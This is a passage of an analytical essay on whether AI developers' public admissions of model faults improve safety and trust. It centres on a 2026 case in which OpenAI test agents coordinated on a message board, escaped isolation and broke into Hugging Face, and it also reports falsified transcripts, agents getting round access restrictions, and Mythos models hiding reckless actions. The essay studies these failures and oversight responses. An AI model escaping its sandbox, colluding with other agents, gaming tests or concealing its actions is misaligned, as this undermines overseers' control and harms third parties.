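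In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made a potentially more important promise to have outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this for AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for others. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

The most concrete public step towards this is OpenAI's set of agreements with four evaluators. But these give access for particular assessments, while an evaluator with a permanent place inside the company could see a problem develop before anyone thought to commission a test. To judge whether either company has kept its pledge, outsiders would need to know who the evaluators are, what they can examine without asking permission and whether they can publish unwelcome conclusions. The Illinois audit rules at least settle payment, access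 and publication in advance, but those auditors check legal compliance, whereas an embedded evaluator could investigate whether a model is safe.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally enforceable. Better controls could still prevent faults, but an external auditor helps the public judge a launch only if someone publishes the findings.

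### Should disclosure be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory disclosure is that customers can't reliably punish developers for withholding shortcomings, so a developer that discloses them can look worse than one that doesn't. If every developer has to publish results for the same risks, disclosure puts a developer at less of a disadvantage and a missing result is easier to notice. SB 53's preamble similarly argues that voluntary reports haven't been consistent enough or sufficient to protect the public.

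Some supporters of regulation think disclosure alone is too weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without outside verification, officials may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. It quotes an expert report for California's governor, which uses the tobacco industry as an example of companies distorting public understanding despite the evidence. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) questions whether a law centred on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk. A company can accurately disclose that its safeguards are poor. The Illinois audits address the lack of outside verification better than they address the limits of disclosure itself. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) sees them as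 part of a broader shift away from relying on companies' own reports.

Opponents of mandatory disclosure worry that lawyers will take over the writing. An engineer who voluntarily explains a strange result may speculate about its cause, but a lawyer who fears a penalty will prefer a sentence that is hard to prove wrong. American companies' annual reports to investors suggest this is a real danger. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence's *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (2017) found that the reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013. New disclosure requirements explained most of the extra length.

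Longer reports can still be informative. *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more about them in the risk section of their filings, and that investors seemed to use the information. Compulsory reports may therefore be dull and defensive but still better than none, at least for readers with the time and expertise to interpret them.

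Many of the most useful contents of AI system cards are numbers. A law could require developers to disclose the failure rate, the number of test runs, the version tested and the previous model's result under the same settings. Lawyers would find these details much harder to dilute than a general description of risk. SB 53 requires only "summaries" of results, so developers can either report these details or describe risk in general terms.

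Requiring fixed numbers might lead companies to concentrate on the required tests and neglect new ones. The best compromise is probably a short compulsory set of results, updated regularly, with protection for honest mistakes in explaining them. SB 53 already exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so a developer can suggest a tentative cause for a fault without risking a penalty under that law merely because the explanation turns out to be wrong.

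## Does admitting faults make later models safer?

Disclosure is worth much more if it makes later models safer. A developer that has to explain a fault in public may investigate it more thoroughly. Rivals can look for the same fault in their own models. Outsiders can check the explanation and hold the developer to the changes it promised.

Admitting a fault can make a developer less likely to fix it, if getting credit for candour makes the repair seem less urgent. A developer can also train its models to pass a published test without removing the underlying fault. And people can get used to a fault. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how, before the 1986 explosion, NASA repeatedly recorded damage to the space shuttle's rocket seals and came to accept it because each flight returned safely.

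Something similar could happen with developers' ability to monitor their models. OpenAI warned in the GPT-6 Astra card that if future models became harder to monitor at a similar rate, it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra then did worse again on some of the monitoring tests, and OpenAI released it. The further decline may not have been large enough to matter. But a warning can easily become a routine paragraph in every new card unless the developer also sets a threshold at which it will hold a model back.

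### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a good case for studying whether disclosure helps a developer learn, because OpenAI has published much of what its staff knew beforehand. The company was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with fewer safeguards than its customers get. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they improvised a message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

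OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. According to its technical report, an agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, during training. Later that month, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to similar activity, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal software service. OpenAI took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the security holes it had found. It resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

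Some employees therefore knew about the messages for about six weeks before the break-in, but their knowledge didn't prevent it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. They repaired the service without recognising the wider problem. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reported that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

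### What changed afterwards

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July and made this public the next day (OpenAI, 2026). The disclosure was fast but hardly voluntary, since Hugging Face had already reported the break-in and might have traced it to OpenAI on its own.

OpenAI then paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks and used the time to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and strengthen alignment training. When it published its findings on 26 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

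OpenAI also now requires automated monitors to check models' written reasoning during all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

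The investigation found causes in the test tasks and the training, which a security patch would not have fixed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from this group. Some of these tasks were impossible, so agents that kept trying had few options except cheating. In one of the research model's training runs, agents had also increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training had reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI is now rewarding models more widely for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

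OpenAI would presumably have tightened its controls after such a serious break-in even if it had kept its role secret. The clearest benefit of its openness was an outside investigation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote a joint report after six days at OpenAI. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions raised by their draft and later to give them a more complete set of transcripts.

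METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers. A developer that only hid the answers better would leave that motive in place. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, which matters to anyone who relies on transcripts to monitor agents.

METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR reports that it removed nothing important to the conclusions except what the report notes. The narrow scope seems to be a bigger limitation, because METR and Redwood examined what the agents had done but not OpenAI's planned fixes or its own investigation process. The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI on both, which is useful but doesn't give the public an independent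 assessment of whether the fixes work.

The new controls soon proved incomplete. OpenAI reported that on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped the run and by 25 September had announced a much wider pause covering training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. In June, staff hadn't stopped even the one test in which agents were exchanging messages. OpenAI seems to have become much better at reacting to escapes but not yet good enough at preventing them.

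### A perfect score on a new test

OpenAI also turned the incident into a test. In the original benchmark, ExploitGym, a model must attack a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI selected some of the hardest tasks and planted a second flag in a system outside the assigned target. This is a honeypot, a tempting target that a well-behaved model should leave alone however often it fails at the real task.

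The 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for Astra in OpenAI's launch post came from this test, which OpenAI ran without production safeguards. The system card also reports 0% for Astra, but 55.4% for Sol at maximum reasoning effort. Different settings or test runs could explain the two Sol figures, and Astra's rate is far lower than either. Astra also solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3% of cases, so its 0% wasn't simply the result of not attempting the task.

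This result is evidence of real improvement. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to target this test or reproduce the incident, although it did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. But the evidence is limited because OpenAI chose the tasks, the bait and the definition of an attack, and the test covers only two planted services in one unusual kind of exercise.

What a zero means also depends on the number of runs. If a model does something in none of *n* independent runs, its true rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as roughly:

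*upper limit = 3 / n*

With 500 runs, for example, the limit is 0.6%. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. Even at 0.6%, 20,000 agents would include about 120 that attacked something they shouldn't. In July, a single agent's message board attracted hundreds of others.

Other tests in the card show smaller improvements.

| What the model does in the test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
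|---|---|---|
| Attacks a honeypot during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions from other agents on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Tries to get around a warning or access restriction at work | 64% | 19% |
| Causes an unintended outcome in office work, under the default rules on asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Receives a serious misbehaviour flag in simulated internal coding | 0.135% | 0.063% |

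The failures disappeared in the two tests that most resemble the July incident, but only became less common in the other three. That's what one would expect if OpenAI had concentrated on the faults that embarrassed it. A more innocent explanation is that attacking a server is an obvious thing to teach a model not to do, while office work involves many ambiguous permissions. Both could be true. Either way, the honeypot result is a poor guide to how much better Astra behaves in general.

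In the coding simulation, monitors flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, even though most other kinds of flag became rarer. This is a concern because exposed credentials had helped the agents get into Hugging Face. UK AISI's test of supply-chain attacks also suggests that the lesson from July hadn't fully carried over to similar situations.

The honeypot test may overstate the older model's danger to customers. OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce attacks on out-of-scope systems more than 100-fold. The newer model's improvement matters most where developers run models without those protections, as in the internal tests that led to the break-in.

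### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI. In incidents dating back to April, its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. The timing makes it plausible, but doesn't establish, that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records. If it did, this would be a good example of one developer learning from another's admission.

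On 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Like OpenAI, it accepted a delay instead of only promising to do better. A misconfigured test should be easier to fix than a model's tendency to break rules, but fixing the configuration only keeps models away from real targets. It doesn't explain why the models attacked those targets once they could reach them, and a later model might find a way out of a correctly configured test, as OpenAI's agents did.

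### Did OpenAI keep its promises of 2025?

After the GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI made several promises about future launches. More than a year later, its public record is enough to check, at least roughly, whether it kept them.

| Promise of May 2025 | What happened later | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before launches | The GPT-5 card included a sycophancy test, but the alignment chapter of the GPT-6 Astra card doesn't report one | Partly kept |
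| Treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch | OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, but released GPT-6.2 Astra with a known regression in honest reporting | Partly kept |
| Sometimes let volunteers test a model before launch | Selected testers tried GPT-6.2 early, but that isn't the same as letting ordinary users volunteer | Unknown |
| Explain known limitations with each ChatGPT update | Several updates have an addendum or appendix, but it's unclear whether every small update has an explanation | Partly kept |

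The evidence on sycophancy is strongest for GPT-5, the first major launch after OpenAI promised to test for it. The August 2025 GPT-5 card reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). OpenAI did not promise to publish every result, so it may still be running these tests without reporting them. The GPT-6 Astra card also reports better results on emotional reliance, a related problem, in long simulated conversations, but these results don't show whether Astra is more or less likely than its predecessor to praise a bad idea.

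The promise to block launches has probably had the most effect, since a kind of fault that OpenAI once mainly tracked helped to stop GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI says it also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before employees can use it widely. This goes further than the original promise. But the promise may not have caused these changes, because the Hugging Face incident and Astra's Critical rating are more obvious reasons for them than a blog post from the previous year.

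It's also unclear how OpenAI would now treat a bad personality, which it had promised to consider a reason to block a launch even without precise measurements. The early testers' complaints about GPT-6.2 are the kind of qualitative warning OpenAI had said it would take more seriously, but a few reviewers' impressions don't necessarily justify stopping a launch. OpenAI made late changes to the model, and it would help to know whether the complaints led to any of them.

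Three months after OpenAI promised to communicate proactively about changes to ChatGPT's models, it removed GPT-4o without notice. Its documentation has since improved, but small differences between versions still make it hard to follow. For instance, OpenAI mentions in a footnote to the GPT-6 Astra launch post that the GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the version that produced its published scores.

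OpenAI made other promises that are harder to check. It clearly broadened its automated tests, but outsiders can't tell, for example, whether it gives hands-on testing more weight in launch decisions. Public promises are most useful when outsiders could show that the developer had broken them. OpenAI could make checking much easier by publishing its own list of promises each year, with the date of each change and a reason for anything it dropped.

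### What pilots get for reporting mistakes

Aviation has a better way to learn from mistakes before they cause a disaster. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

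The accident helped lead to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report unsafe situations and their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, funds the system but doesn't receive the names of those who report. The FAA had started its own reporting programme in 1975, but recognised that people would be more willing to confess to an agency that couldn't punish them.

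If someone breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally won't fine them or suspend their licence, provided they haven't violated the rules in the past five years. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents. NASA's analysts remove identifying details from the reports, look for patterns and warn whoever can fix an urgent problem. They also publish reports in a searchable database, so airlines can use each other's near misses in training.

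AI developers have only parts of a system like aviation's, in which NASA collects confidential reports of near misses. California gives some employees legal protection and collects confidential reports of critical incidents, but its definition of a critical incident is so narrow that it would exclude many near misses. The team that noticed an agent using the message board in May 2026 had no body like NASA to report to, and neither did the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring. No neutral body regularly compares developers' near misses and warns other developers about them.

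METR has proposed an approach closer to aviation's. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or review the investigations, and could run the models involved and analyse their training data. Investigators would have many cases to compare, as METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

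An official body would also depend less on developers' goodwill. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing its Hugging Face report, though it stands by its conclusions. NASA's analysts, by contrast, can read a pilot's report without an invitation from the airline.

Confidentiality would be harder in AI. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but a report about a huge group of misbehaving agents could have come from only a few companies, and perhaps from one small team. Removing names wouldn't do much to protect the person who wrote it. An AI version of ASRS would need stronger protection against retaliation, and might have to delay some reports or combine them with similar cases before sharing them.

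## Does admitting faults earn public trust?

OpenAI said it wanted to rebuild trust in Australia after its model broke into the Medicare statistics service. The philosopher Onora O'Neill thinks this kind of goal is a mistake. *How to trust intelligently* (O'Neill, 2013) argues that sensible people want to trust those who are reliable, competent and honest, and to mistrust everyone else. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she mentions the people who trusted too much and gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff.

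By this standard, a candid system card can succeed by making people trust a model less. Suppose customers rate their trust in two models at 60 out of 100, but only one is reliable. Both developers then publish honest cards, and trust rises to 70 for the reliable model and falls to 30 for the other. Average trust has dropped from 60 to 50, but customers now trust the reliable model 40 points more than the other, so they are much less likely to rely on the wrong one.

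Surveys mostly measure how much people trust AI companies on average. In August 2024, 59% of American adults told Pew Research Center that they had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew published the survey in April 2025, but conducted it before any of the launches described here. In a 2025 Gallup survey, roughly seven in ten Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, more than wanted the companies to do it. Neither result shows whether people distrust the companies that deserve it, or whether candour would change their minds.

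### Revealing bad news first

Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals damaging information about themselves before anyone else does. The idea comes partly from research with mock jurors, who found defendants more credible and were less likely to convict them when the defence brought up incriminating evidence before the prosecution did.

*Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013) tested whether admitting a fault also works for companies. 65 Dutch students read a news article about a fictitious drug company whose cholesterol drug could cause headaches. In one version the company had announced the side effect itself, and in the other an outside agency had discovered it. When offered a free health CD-ROM from the same company, 59% of the first group ordered it, compared with 13% of the second. With so few students, the true gap could be anywhere from about 26 to 66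 percentage points, but it is very unlikely to be zero.

In their second experiment, 71 students read about a company that had spilled chemicals into the Rhine. Those who had also read about the company's earlier troubles rated its trustworthiness at 2.83 out of 5 if it reported the spill itself and 2.31 if an environmental group did. For a company with a good record, the source made no difference (2.77 and 2.78). A third experiment, with 74 students and an insurer that had wrongly rejected claims, found a similar pattern, although students still trusted the insurer with a bad record less than the one with a good record, even when it disclosed the problem itself.

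Fennis and Stroebe offer two explanations. People don't expect a company to speak against its own interests, so it seems more honest when it does. And when an outsider reveals a problem, people may suspect that the company was hiding it and conclude that it is serious.

These experiments compare a company that reveals a fault with one that gets caught. They leave out the company that keeps quiet and gets away with it, which is the comparison a developer cares about when it decides what to put in a system card. Let *a* be people's trust if the fault stays secret, *b* their trust if the company reveals it, and *c* their trust if someone else does. A company that wants only to be trusted should reveal the fault if the probability that it will come out anyway is greater than:

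*(a − b) / (a − c)*

The Rhine experiment gives *b* = 2.83 and *c* = 2.31 for the company with a bad record, but it has no group that never heard of the spill, so *a* is unknown. If *a* were 3.0, the company should reveal the spill if it has more than a 25% chance of being found out. If *a* were 3.5, that threshold would be 56%. For the company with a good record, *b* and *c* are practically equal, so it would gain nothing by confessing, however likely it was to be caught.

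The desire for public trust should make developers most candid about faults that users would notice within days, such as a chatbot that flatters everyone. It gives them much less reason to disclose a regression that appears only in internal tests for sabotage, even though that disclosure is more valuable to the public because nobody else can supply the information.

Confessions may also work less well when they look like public relations. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), Lee found that stealing thunder was effective when participants weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. It also worked better on people strongly attached to the brand. The second finding doesn't fully agree with Fennis and Stroebe's result that companies with a bad record benefit most, though being attached to a brand isn't the same as knowing it has a good record.

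### Apology, denial and silence

How a company should respond to an accusation depends on what it is accused of. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 business students a video of an accountant's job interview. The recruiter said the applicant had filed an incorrect tax return in her previous job. Depending on the version, she had allegedly done so either because she didn't know the tax rules well enough, a fault of competence, or on purpose, a fault of integrity. The applicant then either apologised and took responsibility or denied the accusation.

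In a second experiment, 444 students watched her response and then also read an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent. The table shows how they rated her integrity, from 1 to 7.

| Accusation | What students knew about her guilt | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Nothing certain | 5.32 | 4.27 |
| Dishonesty | Nothing certain | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Incompetence | Guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 |
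| Dishonesty | Guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| Incompetence | Innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 |
| Dishonesty | Innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 |

Kim and colleagues explain this by how people judge others. A skilled accountant can have a bad day, so people don't conclude much about her ability from one error, and they take an apology as a sign that she will do better. But they assume that only a dishonest person would deliberately file a false return. Apologizing for that confirms her dishonesty to them, and a promise to improve doesn't help much.

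Most troublingly, students rated the applicant who was guilty of dishonesty about as high in integrity when she had lied about it (2.72) as when she had confessed (2.63). But they were less willing to hire her after a denial (2.82 out of 7) than after an apology (4.07), so denying guilt is risky when someone might find proof.

Companies may seem to have more integrity when they deny wrongdoing than when they apologise for it. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (2017), Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis had 282 students in Sweden read articles about a fictitious energy company accused of bribing foreign officials. When the evidence was weak, students rated the company's integrity at 3.59 out of 7 if it denied the bribes and 2.44 if it apologised. Denial still did better, by 3.16 to 2.43, when there was hidden-camera footage of a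 bribe, although Fuoli and colleagues had expected the footage to reverse the result. Students' willingness to rely on the company was about the same either way.

Part of the reason may be that students didn't find the footage conclusive, rating the strength of the evidence at only 4.84 out of 7. The experiment also measured their reactions right after reading, and a denial that is well received at first can look much worse after an investigation.

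Other research has found that apologies can help. In an experiment with 368 participants, *Communication after an integrity-based trust violation* (Brühl, Basel and Kury, 2018) found that an apology after an ethical failure restored trust because people found it more credible than an excuse or a refusal to explain. But the apology also did harm, presumably because it made the organisation look more responsible. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) concluded from two laboratory studies that silence is a poor response to accusations about either competence or integrity, since it neither disputes guilt nor promises improvement.

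### A missed bug and an overruled warning

The three bugs that made Claude worse in 2025 were faults of competence, so admitting them in detail probably did Anthropic little harm and may have helped. OpenAI's decision to launch the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts is harder to classify. It could have been an honest misjudgement of conflicting evidence, but people who suspect that OpenAI cared more about popularity than users' welfare will see it as a fault of integrity.

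OpenAI's post-mortem on GPT-4o was far more useful than its first article, which didn't mention the experts the company had overruled. But Kim and colleagues' results suggest that the post-mortem could easily have earned OpenAI less trust. Developers that want to look good therefore have a reason to explain the bug and leave out their own decisions, and most of them do roughly that.

Kim and colleagues also point out that the tax return was the same in every version of their interview, and only the description of the motive differed. Developers usually get to describe their own motives first. Anthropic, for example, called the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 "the wrong tradeoff", which suggests a misjudgement, although it had hidden them on purpose. That description may be fair, but evidence of what the company discussed beforehand would be a better guide to its motives than its choice of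 words.

The laboratory results may not fully apply to AI developers. Most of the participants were students who read about people or companies they had never dealt with and gave their opinions within minutes. People who use a chatbot every day have their own experience of it, and may care more about whether the fault recurs than about how the developer apologised. They also see successive admissions. An apology promises improvement, and a developer that apologises for the same kind of fault at the next launch has broken that promise. Culture may matter too. Zhou and Shin's *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western settings and concluded that revealing bad news first may not work equally well everywhere.

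The finding that people judge a mistake differently from a deception is the most likely to apply to AI companies, because it follows from how people think about character in general. The size of the effects is much less certain. If the public already has a low opinion of AI companies, as the Pew survey suggests, Fennis and Stroebe's results give some hope that those companies would benefit from openness.

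There seem to be no published experiments on how people react when AI developers disclose their own models' faults. One would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could show people summaries of a reliable model and an unreliable one, then ask which tasks they would give each. Some people would see the faults described by the developer, some would see them described by an outside tester, and some would see summaries that left them out. The best kind of disclosure would be the one that most increased trust in the reliable model relative to the unreliable one, even if it reduced trust overall.

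Such an experiment would need far more people than the early ones had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, it would need about 16/*d*² people in each group. A small effect of 0.2 therefore requires about 400 people per group, whereas each of Fennis and Stroebe's experiments had fewer than 80 people in total.

### Was the Claude Mythos Preview card a sales pitch?

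In April 2026, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered to selected industry partners for finding and fixing flaws in their own software. Anthropic called it "the best-aligned model that we have released to date" on essentially every dimension it could measure, according to a passage quoted in *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card*. But in the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic also admits that in rare cases the model took reckless, excessive measures to finish a difficult task, and that earlier versions sometimes seemed to hide that they had done so.

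Anthropic considered the model both its best aligned and its most dangerous. Both can be true because expected harm depends on how often a model misbehaves and how much damage it does each time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an older model acts recklessly in 10 of 10,000 tasks and does $100 of damage each time, which comes to 10 cents per task. A new model acts recklessly in 2 of 10,000 tasks, but people give it more access, and each incident does $2,000 of damage. Its expected damage is 40 cents per task, four times the older model's.

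Critics still had good reason to suspect a sales pitch. A warning that a model is dangerous because it is so capable also advertises its capability. Many employers would consider the admitted fault, trying too hard to finish the job, a strength. Admitting it also makes it easier to believe the much bigger claim that the model is well aligned. Because Anthropic chose the tests and decided what to publish, readers couldn't tell whether it had left out less flattering faults. The partners' limited access didn't remove the commercial motive, since the company launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two months later.

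Some critics disputed the central claim. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, quotes one who argued that Anthropic could at most claim new high scores on its own alignment benchmarks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, went further. He argued that the model's visible strategic thinking about unwanted actions had been a valuable warning sign, and that Anthropic had trained it away only superficially. If he's right, the good scores give false reassurance about a problem that is still there.

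Suspicion of companies' motives extends beyond this card. When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, Denis Newman-Griffis welcomed the decision but told the Science Media Centre that the more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change follows.

The best reply to the charge is that Anthropic made claims that others could, at least in principle, check.

| Claim about Mythos Preview | Who could check it | What has happened since |
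|---|---|---|
| It sometimes takes reckless measures | Partners, from records of their own use | Anthropic reported similar behaviour in Mythos 5 |
| It misbehaves less than earlier Claude models | Anyone with access to both models and the same tests | Anthropic's later tests still ranked it ahead, but they aren't independent |
| Its good behaviour reflects good underlying aims | Nobody, from behaviour alone | Critics and Anthropic still disagree |

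Anthropic's later tests therefore support the two more modest claims, but the most important one remains unresolved. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar distinction in *Claude Mythos*. He judged the model highly aligned for practical purposes, by the standards of language models, which is a much narrower claim than saying its underlying aims are good.

The card for the next models is better evidence that Anthropic's candour wasn't just publicity. In it, Anthropic rated Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview on alignment. A company interested only in marketing would presumably have called every new model its best aligned yet. Anthropic also reported that its analysis of the model's internal workings indicated Mythos 5 is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. This admission makes the product look bad and is hard to mistake for a boast about diligence.

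A company can want publicity and still tell the truth, so its motive is less useful for judging an admission than whether the admission would hurt the developer if true and whether others could show it to be false. "Our model is so powerful that we're worried" would do the developer little harm and is hard to disprove. "Our new model is slightly worse than our last one on this test" is unflattering, and others can check it if the developer publishes the test.

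### Why the most open developer can look the worst

Even a truthful and damaging admission may not earn a developer the trust it deserves, because far more people read headlines than system cards. After OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, Transformer ran the headline "GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it". The headline fairly summarized an important finding, but a developer that had refused METR access would have avoided such coverage, whether or not its model cheated.

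Suppose one developer's model has 10 serious faults, and the developer finds and reports eight of them. A rival's model has 20, but the rival tests less and reports only five. People who judge the models by the number of reported faults will trust the wrong company, and the easiest way for the careful developer to improve its image would be to test less.

Kim and colleagues' pilot study suggests that trust can fall before anyone has established the facts. Among students who heard only that the accountant had filed the false return deliberately, ratings of her integrity fell from 5.11 to 2.14 out of 7, although the claim was hearsay. A developer that publishes an early, uncertain finding about deception in its model may therefore suffer most of the loss of trust even if the finding later turns out to be an artefact of the test.

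Independent testing of every major model would help, because a developer that reports no faults could no longer seem better just because it hadn't looked for any. The Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that a good audit can reveal whether trust is deserved, and so give people reasons to refuse it as well as to grant it. Journalists could also ask how many tests each company ran before comparing their faults.
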